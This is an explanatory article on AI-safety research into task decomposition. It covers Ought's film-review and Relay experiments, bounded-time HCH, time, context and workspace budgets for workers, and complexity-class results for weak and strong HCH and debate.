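# Limiting the workers in task-decomposition experiments: time, context and workspace budgets

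## What a limited worker is and why experiments need one

Task decomposition means answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving each to a different person or program, and combining the answers. Researchers in AI safety study it because AI systems can produce work too long or too difficult for one person to check. If people could split the checking into many small judgements, each manageable for one person, they might be able to supervise systems whose output none of them understands as a whole. Several proposals for training and overseeing AI assume this can work.

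Researchers have tested that assumption since 2018, first with human participants and later with language models too. Every such experiment needs a limit on how much each participant may see and do, such as ten minutes of work or a few hundred characters of text. If the limit is loose, the experiment may succeed without testing anything, but if it is very tight, the experiment may fail merely because participants use up their time reading the question.

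### A film review in fragments

Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, ran an experiment of this kind to test whether people who never saw a film review could tell true claims about it from false ones (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked further quotations to undermine each step.

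At least four judges then rated each step of the argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. The quotations ran to about 200 characters and a review to perhaps 5,000, and the judges saw neither the review nor the other steps. If the pooled rating of any step was low, Ought classed the whole claim as false.

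Each judge here is a *worker*, the person (or, in other experiments, the language-model call) that handles one piece of a divided task. Each piece is a *node*, and the nodes form a tree with the original question at the top. One worker usually handles each node, though some designs pass a node to several workers in turn.

The film judges received a tree that somebody else had drawn up, but in many designs the workers split the question themselves. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of calculating 351 × 5019. The worker at the top may ask a *subquestion*, such as 300 × 5019, which goes to a second worker as a new node, and the second worker may split it again. The answer then appears in the first worker's *workspace*, which holds everything that a worker can see and edit at a node: the question, any notes, and the subquestions with their answers.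 The first worker can use the answer, 1,505,700, without knowing how the second arrived at it or telling the second what it is for.

A *budget* is a limit on work. The *per-node budget* applies to one node and is measured in minutes, characters, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or steps. The *tree budget* applies to the total work of all the nodes under one top-level question.

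### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the research programme, starts from a thought experiment. In fifteen minutes at a computer a person can look things up, calculate and weigh considerations, but probably cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a question about supersymmetry. Suppose that the person may delegate up to 100 tasks during those minutes to copies who also have fifteen minutes each, but who run so fast that their answers come back at once. Suppose next that every copy has 100 copies of its own. Two levels of this make 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a working year, though nobody has thought for longer than a quarter of an hour. (Without any cap on the number of copies, the arrangement becomes HCH, the ideal that the experiments approximate.)

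Ought's Factored Cognition Hypothesis conjectures, roughly, that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that are self-contained, that a person can interpret, and that are easier to solve than the original task. An experiment has to put a number on "easier". In Relay, programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles, so the experiment tested the hypothesis for people who each work for at most ten minutes before handing over.

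In *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, Ought asked a much stronger version of the question: whether some simple procedure, given enough short contributions, can match every other method on every task. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that the answer is no. A yes would mean that a crowd of short-term workers could do any task that now takes a person years to learn, without that learning. Ought also conceded that the question is not precise, because somebody has to decide which of two solutions is better, and for a complex task a person cannot do that just by looking at them. The experiments test a more modest question, on one kind of task at a time.

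The hypothesis's demanding requirement is that subtasks be "self-contained", meaning that someone can solve each one without knowing anything about the larger task. A worker on one piece of a hard physics problem should not need to see the whole problem or even know that it concerns physics. Ordinary teamwork is less strict, since the engineer who designs a car's battery at least knows that it is for a car.

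One of the false claims in the film experiment illustrates the difficulty. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as a reader of the full review could gather from remarks scattered through it (one of the group is a college graduate). Ought describes the general case with two conditional probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the short quotation and t the full text. Then

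P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Ought found it hard to extract a 200-character rebuttal that would close the gap, so the node lacked something that any judge, however able, would have needed.

### Why the hypothesis needs a limit

Ought treats a worker as a function H from one string of text to another. A task goes in at a terminal, and if no answer comes within fifteen minutes the terminal returns "timeout". A method of decomposition is then an algorithm f(x, n), which takes a task x and may call H at most n times. The simplest such algorithm makes one call and does no decomposing at all:

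f(x, n) = H(x)

The one-call algorithm solves only what H can solve in fifteen minutes. If H had a day, it would solve a great many tasks, and if H had several years, it would solve most of what a single person could ever do. The hypothesis would then be true of all those tasks, but only trivially, because not splitting a task would count as a way of splitting it. An experiment has the same problem if its workers have enough time and text for the whole task, because a right answer at the top may be the work of one person who ignored the tree.

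An experiment therefore needs a *binding limit*, one that changes what workers do, because without it a single worker could do the task alone. The limit must apply to something the task uses up. A review of 5,000 characters is about 850 words and takes roughly four minutes to read, so a fifteen-minute limit would not have stopped the film judges from doing the whole job, but the limit on text did.

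Ought also checked that the judges could not rely on general knowledge. When they saw only the bare claim, their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and in a forced choice they guessed right for 20 of 51. With a two-level tree of subclaims and quotations, accuracy reached 69%, against 55% for bare claims. However, Ought fitted the cut-offs for each condition after the fact, to catch as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of "true" verdicts correct. Two other settings it reported for the trees gave only 59% and 55%, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. Any gain must have come from the tree, since no judge had the text. The experts who built the trees did have the text, so the experiment is evidence about whether limited workers can check a decomposition, but not about whether they can produce one.

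Workers who remember earlier tasks can get around a limit on what each workspace shows. In a 2018 progress update, Ought reported only informal trials of Mosaic, its web application for question trees, with a single user at a time. Someone who fills in every node alone remembers the overall problem, even if each workspace shows only a sentence. Ought planned a trial with about five people to find out how much harder decomposition becomes when workers are actually isolated. The idealised worker H leaves the pool after fifteen minutes and never returns, so H can't carry memories from one node to another.

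Some experiments with language models have relied on the model's inability to do a task instead of imposing a limit. EleutherAI, a research collective, had GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) work through toy arithmetic tasks in pieces. GPT-3 could not otherwise solve these tasks, so success is some evidence that the decomposition helped. Later models can do many such sums unaided, and an experimenter who repeated the exercise with one of them would have to impose a limit to learn much.

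### Three reasons for a limit

Making the test informative is one reason to limit workers. Researchers have two others, and these do not always call for the same limit.

A limited worker can stand in for an overseer who lacks the expertise to judge the work. Ought hopes that people with no knowledge of a field will eventually be able to spot-check complex arguments by its experts. Film reviews are easy to read, so they model that situation poorly unless the experimenter withholds most of the text. Withholding text also sets the film experiment apart from debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which two sides argue before a judge. The judge in a debate usually sees all of it, whereas Ought's judges rated single steps. The later tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition*, written for people who build programs from language-model calls, similarly distinguishes outcome-based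 systems, where supervisors check only the final result, from process-based systems, where they check each step of the reasoning. Supervising steps is feasible only if they are small enough for a supervisor to understand.

The remaining reason comes from machine learning, and it was Ought's main reason for the fifteen-minute limit. Ought saw two obvious ways to train a model on hard cognitive tasks and expected neither to scale. Training on finished solutions limits the model to the quality that people can produce, and rewarding solutions for looking good does not ensure that they are good. Ought instead favoured Iterated Distillation and Amplification, which alternates two operations. First, a person performs one short step of a task, with a model available to answer subquestions. Then a new model learns to reproduce quickly what the person and the old model did together. The new model becomes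 the assistant in the next cycle.

Such a scheme needs many examples of people taking single steps, and ten-minute examples are far easier to collect than ten-year ones. Short steps also leave a fuller record. If a worker arrives knowing nothing about the task and leaves 15 minutes later, nearly everything task-specific they acted on is in the workspace. Ought also wants the visible part of any workspace to have a fixed finite size, so that a worker's behaviour amounts to a finite table of inputs and responses. Someone could in principle check such a table, unlike a person's conduct over a year.

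These aims can call for different limits. An informative test only needs a limit well short of what the whole task requires, so a day per worker might do for a task that takes a year. An experiment that imitates an overseer should match what the overseer could really check. For data collection, the best steps are the shortest ones that still get anything done. Fifteen minutes may be a sensible compromise, but choosing it for one of these purposes does not ensure that it suits the others.

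### What an experimenter can limit

Experiments can limit workers by quantities other than time. Most of the human examples below come from Ought's experiments and theoretical work, while the model examples are natural counterparts to them, not rules that particular studies used.

| Quantity | Human example | Model example |
|---|---|---|
| Time or computation at a node | Fifteen minutes to answer, then a timeout | A cap on the tokens that one call may generate, reasoning included |
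| Text in view at once (*context limit*) | One subclaim and a few quotations, never the review | A cap on the tokens in the model's input |
| Text passed in and out over a node's life (*bandwidth limit*) | Questions and answers of a sentence or two | A cap on all the tokens that a node receives and returns |
| Notes kept | Notes short enough for the next worker to read in the time allowed | No history between calls, or a scratchpad of fixed length |
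| Subquestions (*branching cap*) | Up to 100 delegated tasks per person | A maximum number of further calls per call |
| Levels of the tree (*depth cap*) | Claim, subclaims and quotations, with no further nesting | Calls at the lowest level cannot make calls of their own |
| Total work (*tree budget*) | At most n calls to a fifteen-minute worker | A ceiling on calls or tokens for one top-level question |

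The limits in these rows interact. Reading takes people time, so a short time limit also limits how much text they can read, whether or not the experimenter intended it. A language model can take in a long document in seconds, so clock time is a poor measure of how much it has seen.

Notes draw on the time budget too. Ought describes a design in which workers take turns at a single question, and for three workers writes it as

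f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost call runs first. Its worker receives the task, is told that two calls remain, and has no partial answer to start from. The first worker's partial answer then goes to the second worker, whose own answer goes to the third. Each later worker has to spend time reading what it receives. The time workers spend reading earlier work, asking questions and handing over is *overhead*. If the notes grow with every turn, overhead can eventually fill the whole fifteen minutes.

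No worker could sort a list of a million elements in fifteen minutes if it arrived as plain text. For data too large to read, Ought uses the *pointer*, a label that a worker can pass on without reading the data behind it, or open by using part of its budget. With pointers, a tree of workers can process a whole book although each worker reads only a few sentences.

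## The ideal being approximated: HCH with a time limit

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about how a person would answer a question with unlimited help from copies of himself. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in January 2016, describes a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Ought took much of its theory of decomposition from Christiano, and its experiments try out small, feasible pieces of this tree of consultations.

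In symbols, let M(q) be the machine's answer to a question q, and let H(q, M) be Hugh's answer when he can use the machine. HCH is then a machine for which

M(q) = H(q, M)

holds for every question q.

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to make "a human's enlightened judgment" precise, though he thought it had plenty of problems. Since nobody can build HCH, he also defined practical versions. One, HCHᴾ, is a prediction algorithm P's guess at what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. It can't be more capable than P, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. Iterated Distillation and Amplification never builds the whole tree either. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the nearest thing to HCH appears in the amplification step, when copies of the current model divide a task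 among themselves.

Christiano's definition does not fix how long Hugh may think, so Rafael Harth, in a comment on it, treats HCH as a family of schemes, HCH_{h,t}, where h is the human and t is the time each copy has. This is *bounded-time HCH*, and Ought's fifteen-minute worker is the case t = 15 minutes. Harth thinks it is unclear whether there is any human h for whom a tree with t = 1 hour would answer questions at a superintelligent level. He says this depends on some version of the Factored Cognition Hypothesis.

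### Why the questions have to run out

If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, each copy does the same and nobody ever does any work. The equation above then doesn't determine the answer, because H(q, M) is now M(q), and M(q) = M(q) is true whatever the machine answers. A commenter called cousin_it raised a worse possibility, that an answer could brainwash Hugh into returning it, which would also satisfy the equation. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless every chain of questions ends. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out.

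A stopping rule removes the ambiguity. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, suggested that Hugh should ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own, in some sense that prevents an endless descent. Vaniver, also a commenter, gave a more practical rule, under which Hugh answers what he can, splits what is too complicated, and reports back if he could make no progress. Hugh can also pass along the history of the questions above him, so that a copy notices when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. If the rule guarantees an end, the answers at the bottom determine the ones above them, and only one solution remains, provided that Hugh always responds to the same material in the same way.

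A time limit is no substitute for such a rule, because every copy starts with a fresh fifteen minutes and the chain of copies can still go on forever. Kennaway also suspected that Hugh would gain only speed from the machine, since it would return what he would have worked out alone. That may be true if Hugh has unlimited time, but if he has to stop after fifteen minutes, he would never reach most of those answers alone.

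### Why the clock has to stop

Bounded-time HCH also needs each human's time limit to exclude the time his copies spend working. Harth describes time as freezing for a human who consults a subtree until the subtree returns an answer. Ought makes the same assumption in its theory, where every sub-call returns instantly.

Without the assumption that Hugh's clock stops while his copies work, his fifteen minutes would limit the whole tree. If he needs five minutes to read and divide a question and five more to combine the answers, his copies have only five minutes to work. A copy with five minutes can read its question but can't delegate anything. Hugh could widen the tree by consulting many copies at once, but it would still be only two levels deep. With a stopped clock, a worker at the hundredth level has the same fifteen minutes as the worker at the top.

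### Ought's finite version

HCH has no limit on the number of copies, whereas an experiment has to stop somewhere. Ought's notation f(x, n), with its cap of n calls to a fifteen-minute worker, covers both. A hundred workers who take turns at one question supply 25 hours of work, though each of them has to catch up from his predecessors' notes. Recursion lets a worker hand parts of the task to others instead:

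f(x, n) = H(x, H_{limit n})

Here H_{limit n} stands for workers whom the first worker may call, and who may call others in turn, as long as the whole tree uses at most n calls. The 100 calls still add up to 25 hours of work, but each worker now needs to understand only one question and the answers to its subquestions. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

Any real system has a finite n, so Ought wanted a guarantee about finite trees. The guarantee would be roughly that, for every task x and every "achievable" quality of solution, the system can reach that quality with some finite amount of computation, meaning a large enough n in f.

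Nobody has proved this, and it isn't yet precise enough to prove. Ought puts "achievable" in quotation marks, and a theorem would need a definition of that word, a measure of quality for tasks such as investment advice, and a mathematical description of what a person does in fifteen minutes. Zhu lists formalising such guarantees among the major open questions in Christiano's programme. Even a proof might have little practical use, because a finite n can still be too large for anyone to pay for.

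More calls can also make the answer worse. Ought points out that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single error spoils the result, then a tree of 100 calls succeeds 37% of the time and a tree of 1,000 almost never. In strict HCH, putting the same question to several workers and comparing their answers does not help, because identical copies with identical workspaces make identical mistakes. To catch errors by comparison, the tree would have to approach each question in several different ways.

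One argument for optimism is that a weaker thinker can make up for ability with time. Zhu illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem. Assume that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove the theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic alone. Assume also that for each drop of 20 points, a person needs 100 years to make the progress that the cleverer one makes in a single year. Then someone with an IQ of 120 needs

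2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The conclusion follows if one grants the exchange rate, but a sceptic will deny that any such rate exists, because some ideas are out of a given person's reach however long they work. Zhu reports that Christiano expects a threshold, with chimpanzees below it and most humans who exceed some level of intelligence above it. The argument also concerns one person who remembers two billion years of work. Each member of a bounded-time tree remembers at most fifteen minutes of it, so applying the argument to the tree still requires the Factored Cognition Hypothesis.

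### One day each, ten queries, ten levels

In the discussion under Christiano's text, cousin_it complained that he had trouble forming intuitions about a model without resource limits. He proposed a specific case in which each human can think for one day and make ten queries to the next level, with ten levels in total, and asked for the hardest problem this arrangement could solve.

Counting the person at the top as the first level, the tree contains

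1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people.

Since each person works for a day, the whole tree takes 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about 3 million person-years. Nine tenths of the work happens at the lowest level, where a billion people each spend a day answering a question and can't ask anyone for help. The calendar time depends on how people ask their questions. If everyone sends out all ten at once, the tree finishes in ten days, because the longest chain contains ten people. If everyone waits for each answer before asking the next question, and nothing else runs in the meantime, it takes the full 3 million years. Both cases satisfy the one-day limit, because a person's clock stops while they wait for answers.

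Christiano guessed that such a tree, starting without any calculus, could roughly work its way up to general relativity, provided that its members may also use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

In reply, cousin_it doubted the guess, arguing that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. The thread contains no answer.

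I find the request harder to dismiss than the guess's sheer ambition.

Each further level multiplies the total work by ten, so three more levels would cover even Zhu's two billion years, but each person still has only a day. Somebody near the top who knows no calculus has to recognise within that day that curved geometry might bear on gravity, working from ten answers written by people who know no calculus either. Routine calculation may not require any single person to be fluent, because one worker can apply a rule that another has explained. A defender of the guess would say the same of deciding which theory to look for, but that is much less clear.

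### Weak and strong HCH

Christiano's condition about pointers separates two versions of the ideal. In *weak HCH*, a human sends a copy a question and receives an answer, both in ordinary text, and has no further contact with that copy. The question and answer must be short enough to write and read in the time allowed.

*Strong HCH* relaxes this, though writers describe it differently. In Ought's account, messages can contain pointers to data and to other agents, and a human can send a follow-up message to a copy consulted earlier. Each message creates a new version of the copy and leaves the old one intact, so no worker can alter another's workspace without his knowledge. Zhu instead describes humans who talk to one another directly and share an external memory they can all read and write. He also warns that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the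 strong one.

The difference between weak and strong HCH should matter most for accumulated knowledge. Zhu considers how the HCH of a person who knows no calculus could work out how to build a rocket. This sounds difficult to him for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where the knowledge would be stored in the shared memory and the humans would tend it like ants in a colony. He says he is somewhat confused about the details.

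Follow-up messages can weaken the time limit, however. If a copy remembers its earlier conversations, a parent who consults it 100 times for fifteen minutes each ends up with an assistant who has 25 hours' experience of the problem. For real experiments, Ought proposes giving each message to a different person, who sees the earlier workspace but has none of the earlier worker's memories.

### What the tree adds to a polynomial-time human

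Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work they need grows with input length n, offers a way to compare these versions. *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced this approach for debate, and Evan Hubinger extended it to HCH and several other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He replaces the human with an algorithm that can solve any problem in P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The human can question a model and get answers instantly, as with the stopped clock. Hubinger then asks which problems the model would always answer correctly if training had worked perfectly.

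| Arrangement | Class reached in Hubinger's lists | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| A model that imitates the human alone | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Weak HCH | PSPACE, later raised to EXP | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Solvable by any program that always halts |

The proofs use a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells. At each step the head reads a symbol, then follows a fixed table of rules to write a symbol and possibly move to a neighbouring cell. For weak HCH, Hubinger's strategy is to write the machine's entire state and tape into a question. The human carries out one step and passes the new state and tape to a copy, who does the next. When the machine halts, the answer is passed back along the chain to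 the first human. Each human only has to copy a tape of polynomial length and apply one rule, but the chain can be exponentially long. Every worker asks exactly one subquestion, so the gain comes entirely from the chain's depth.

A machine that runs for exponential time may fill a tape too long for anyone to copy. Hubinger's July 2020 follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, has the human ask about single cells instead. To find the machine's state after step i, the human asks for its state after step i − 1 and the symbols under the head and on either side of it, then applies the machine's rule. Copies of the human answer those questions in the same way, back to step 0, where the starting position is known. The step numbers become enormous but are still short when written down (2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits).

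The strategy as printed contains two small mistakes. It starts with a blank tape instead of one holding the input, and when asked about the cell the head has just left, it returns the old symbol instead of the new one. The human can easily fix both by reading the input from the question and the new symbol from the rule. A commenter on Hubinger's first post had sketched a version that avoids both mistakes by asking whether a given cell holds a given symbol at a given time. The result therefore seems sound, and it is a real gain because EXP provably contains problems outside P. Like Hubinger's other results, it is only a lower bound, so the arrangements might be able to do more.

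In strong HCH, the human receives pointers to the two halves of the tape and opens only the part next to the head. The length of the tape no longer matters, so the HCH tree can run any program that eventually halts.

These results ignore how many humans the tree needs. If nobody reuses an answer, simulating 100 steps by the single-cell method takes more than 10³⁰ humans, although there are only about 20,000 different questions. Vaniver had noticed the same waste in a more natural example, where workers trying to prove a conjecture might prove one lemma thousands of times in different branches of the tree. Ought suggests storing answers for reuse, which would help any practical system a great deal.

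Another commenter raised a more basic objection: complexity classes describe how problems scale, whereas humans have fixed resources. A person can solve small instances of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, though that problem is in P. The objection is especially strong for bounded-time HCH, because the polynomial-time human gets more time as the input grows and a fifteen-minute worker doesn't. In weak HCH with t fixed at fifteen minutes, an input that takes an hour to read can't enter the tree as a question.

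Pointers therefore matter more to a fifteen-minute worker than to Hubinger's idealised one. Ought observes that a worker who simulates one step of a Turing machine needs to see only the current place on the tape, which takes seconds however long the tape is. With pointers and unlimited calls, even very brief workers can run any program, but they need to have the program first. Nobody knows an algorithm for discovering general relativity, so the tree would have to find one by the same short steps. The commenter had a related reason for finding Hubinger's proofs less persuasive than the original proof for debate. He did not expect any of these systems to work by simulating Turing machines in practice.

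### From the full tree to an experiment

Even a tree of modest depth is too large to run in full. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that if every node has q subquestions and the tree is d steps deep, checking all the bottom nodes takes q^d queries. For cousin_it's tree, which is nine steps deep, that is the billion people at the lowest level. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) also treats the full computation as too large to run, so a protocol has to skip most of it.

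Debate avoids visiting the whole tree by following one path. Two opposing debaters choose which branch to dispute at each level, so a debate through cousin_it's tree would visit ten of the 1.1 billion nodes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, if a circuit of size s can compute the answer, a judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The result doesn't show whether the underlying tree gives good answers when its workers are people, and systematic human bias can spoil the full computation even if no branches are skipped. In an online comment, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, separates the question of whether the full computation would be safe, even with small changes to it, from the question of whether training for debate produces something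 close to it.

Experiments with human workers usually run a small tree with few people instead, and this changes the ideal in several ways. For example, a tree with three subquestions per node and three levels has 13 nodes, so if five people share the work, at least one of them handles three or more nodes and may remember something from one to the next.

The workers are also different people. A copy of Hugh would know what Hugh meant by an ambiguous question, but a stranger may not, so a tree can fail through miscommunication that would not occur in HCH. A tree can also succeed because one worker happens to know the subject, rather than because of the decomposition.

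A shallow tree's failure is limited evidence. At fifteen minutes per node, a tree of 13 nodes supplies three and a quarter hours of work. Almost anyone would expect it to fail at a task that would take a competent person a week, and that failure is hardly evidence about a tree with millions of nodes. Success on a task that needs two hours would be informative.

Finally, an experimenter can stop the timer while a real worker waits for an answer, but the worker keeps thinking.

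## Setting a time limit for human workers

An experimenter can limit a person's time with a timer, but has to decide when it starts, whether it runs while the worker waits for an answer, what happens when it reaches zero, and what the next worker receives. Depending on these choices, a worker with a ten-minute limit may get two minutes of useful thinking or an hour.

### Starting and stopping the clock

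When the timer starts determines whether reading counts toward the limit. In Relay, Ought's game in which programmers took ten-minute turns at a puzzle, the page that enforced the limit also contained the puzzle and the earlier players' notes, so reading used up part of each turn. Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, used a digital jigsaw whose timer started only when a worker moved the first piece, so workers could study the pieces beforehand without using any of their time. This hardly matters for a jigsaw, but untimed reading could double the time available to a worker who inherits several pages of notes.

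When time runs out, an experiment can discard unfinished work or pass it on as it stands. Ought's idealised fifteen-minute worker returns "timeout" if no answer is ready, and any work done so far is lost. Buck Shlegeris, who devised Relay in 2017, wanted each player to reply to an email within ten minutes, and the next player would receive that reply. Both rules force workers to set aside time for writing. When Ought ran Relay, players instead wrote directly into a shared document and a code editor, and the next player inherited whatever was there. Players who ran out of time lost no work, but the next player might find half a sentence or a function that didn't run yet, with no sign of whether the writer had finished.

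Workers can also finish early. In Mosaic, Ought's application for question trees, each workspace had a time budget that ran down while somebody worked in it. At the end of 2018, Ought's participants still had no agreed rule on whether someone with no good use for their remaining time should spend it anyway or give it back.

### While the worker waits for an answer

As in bounded-time HCH, the clock has to stop while a subquestion is out. Ought considers three ways of arranging this with real people.

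The simplest option is to pause the timer while a worker waits for an answer and let the same worker resume when it arrives. This worker remembers the problem and has little to reread. But a person who waits an hour may have had 75 minutes to think on a 15-minute budget, and Ought objects that this breaks one of the project's key constraints. An experimenter could keep the worker busy with another node during the wait, but the worker might then carry knowledge from one node to the other.

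Ought prefers to pause the timer and replace the worker. One person works on the node until they ask the first subquestion, then leaves. When the answer comes back, a second person opens the workspace and continues to the next subquestion, and so on. Nobody can think off the clock, but anything a worker understood but didn't write down is lost. Ought thinks this loss is probably acceptable if workers can add notes to the workspace.

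Replacing workers also takes time. Suppose successive workers share a fifteen-minute budget and each needs four minutes of reading before starting work. A node that asks two subquestions one after the other needs three workers, who spend twelve of the fifteen minutes reading. If the first worker asks both at once, two workers are enough and reading takes eight minutes. Giving each new worker a fresh fifteen minutes leaves more time for work, but the node with three workers then has a budget of 45 minutes. Ought suggests in the same account that it may be better to stop imitating a single worker who takes several actions, and instead give each person fifteen minutes for one action that changes the workspace. The time limit then applies to each step, and the number of steps at a node needs a separate limit.

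Finally, the worker can write down in advance how to combine the answers. Someone who has to calculate 351 × 5019 asks for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019, leaves the instruction "add the two results", and stops working. A program does the addition, so no person has to wait or catch up. Ought notes that this restricts people to computations that are *tail-recursive* with respect to human work, meaning that a person's last act at a node is to hand the task on. Multiplication works easily under this restriction, but judging which of two explanations better fits a set of symptoms does not, because how much weight each subanswer deserves depends on what it says. A worker who has left also can't notice that an answer is absurd and ask again.

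Mosaic came closest to the method that Ought preferred. Ought had expected human managers to assign workspaces to people, but this was harder than it had thought, so a scheduling program did it instead. The program kept two people from working on the same workspace at once and made sure that subquestions were finished before their parents. However, with fewer than a dozen people in a session, a workspace could easily come back to someone who had already seen it.

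### Relay

Relay has no subquestions, so workers don't have to wait for answers to them. Shlegeris got the idea from Christiano's writing on building a capable system from many short contributions. As a trial problem, he suggested finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. He did not know how to solve it and thought he had a 75% chance of solving it alone in five hours.

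Shlegeris imagined that the players would keep a stack of tasks at the top of the email. A first player who saw three possible approaches would add a task to investigate each, and another to read the three reports and pursue the most promising. If the stack ran out and the current player saw no way forward, the next one would sum up what the team had learned and start again. Some tasks would suit the game better than others. He thought that building the visible part of a web application, where the next step is often obvious, might take less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute copies of himself could translate a complicated sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools.

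Ought ran the game under Ben Goldhaber from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a short program, and whose answers the site can check automatically. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem, and expected the relay to be substantially slower. The first player saw only the puzzle, while later players also had the shared notes and code.

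The players started 40 problems and solved 4. In its December 2018 update, Ought counted 98 people, 281 turns and about 47 hours, while its later write-up gives 103 people and 48 hours. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. By the earlier figures, the average turn lasted almost exactly ten minutes, so players used nearly all the time they had.

The average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, which is within the range that one person working alone would have needed. Fifteen of the 40 problems received at most four turns, or 40 minutes. Even if the players had lost no time in handovers, they would have left many of these puzzles unsolved.

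For ten of the problems, Ought's write-up includes a table of the total relay time and an estimate of the time one person would need. Most of the ten ended without a solution, so the relay time is usually how long people had worked when they stopped, and Ought warns against comparing the two columns directly.

In the chain for a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built on one another's work and had the right answer after three turns. Seven people made good progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. A Scoop of Blancmange took thirteen turns and ended with an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counts as a failure, the same as an abandoned problem.

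The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total. Their puzzle, Pandigital Step Numbers, is about numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. The program recorded which digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as not having appeared. A program with this bug would reject 9876543210, whose only 9 is at the front. The bug was still there when the chain reached the last player, and Ought thinks it probably contributed to the failure.

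Finding such a bug by reading the code requires understanding both the puzzle and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. A test would have been easier. Exactly one ten-digit number has the required property, so a player who knew nothing of the code could have worked out the right count for ten digits and left it for the next player to compare with the program's output. Ought lists such tests among the strategies that seemed to help. It also recommends using part of a turn to prepare for the next, by restating the problem more simply and tidying the notes. Another recommendation is to keep a task list that separates good next steps from those still too vague.

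Without such preparation, reading the notes could take the whole turn. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, this player needed all ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to label their notes with brackets and strikethrough so that others would know what to skip. On a puzzle about prime triples, players spent several turns cleaning up the document.

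### The dispute over what Relay shows

In a 2022 essay that he presented as a one-sided rant, the alignment researcher John Wentworth drew the sweeping conclusion that people in Relay had utterly failed to split up the problems, just as experience of real companies would suggest. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating one another's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth added that this story basically matched Ought's own account.

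Wentworth's recollection only partly matches Ought's account. Ought reports messy notes and says that the relay was less efficient than a person working alone. But its account also includes Prize Strings, where players did build on earlier turns, and it doesn't mention a lone solver. Wentworth remembered the turns as about five minutes long, though he said he was unsure, and they were actually twice that long.

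Ought's conclusion was also much narrower than his. It wrote that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler problems, and it said "probably" because nobody had rigorously compared Relay with solo work. The 98 people in the earlier count took fewer than three turns each on average, and Ought found that players tended to need several turns to get a feel for the game. Relay rewards making small contributions that help the next player over trying to get as far as possible. Ought also doubted that all of the players could have solved the puzzles with unlimited time, and those who inherited a stranger's code had no good way to tell whether it was sound. Goldhaber later said that little could be concluded about the larger question, because the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

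If the participant's story is accurate, one person could solve a puzzle within a single turn, so the ten-minute limit did not constrain that person. One or more of the four successes may then have been a single person's work, which would not be evidence for decomposition. Neither side says much about this difficulty.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had also predicted poor results before anyone played, but his reason was that the turns were too short. He argued that explaining a hard idea takes time, even between two copies of the same person, and takes longer between strangers. For the puzzle about cubes, he expected the relay to take over 50 times as long as solo work, or more than 250 hours and 1,500 players for a five-hour problem. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, although he could imagine the fifth player ignoring the first four, finding the solution and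 leaving the others to write the code. In 2022, he thought he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with somewhat harder problems.

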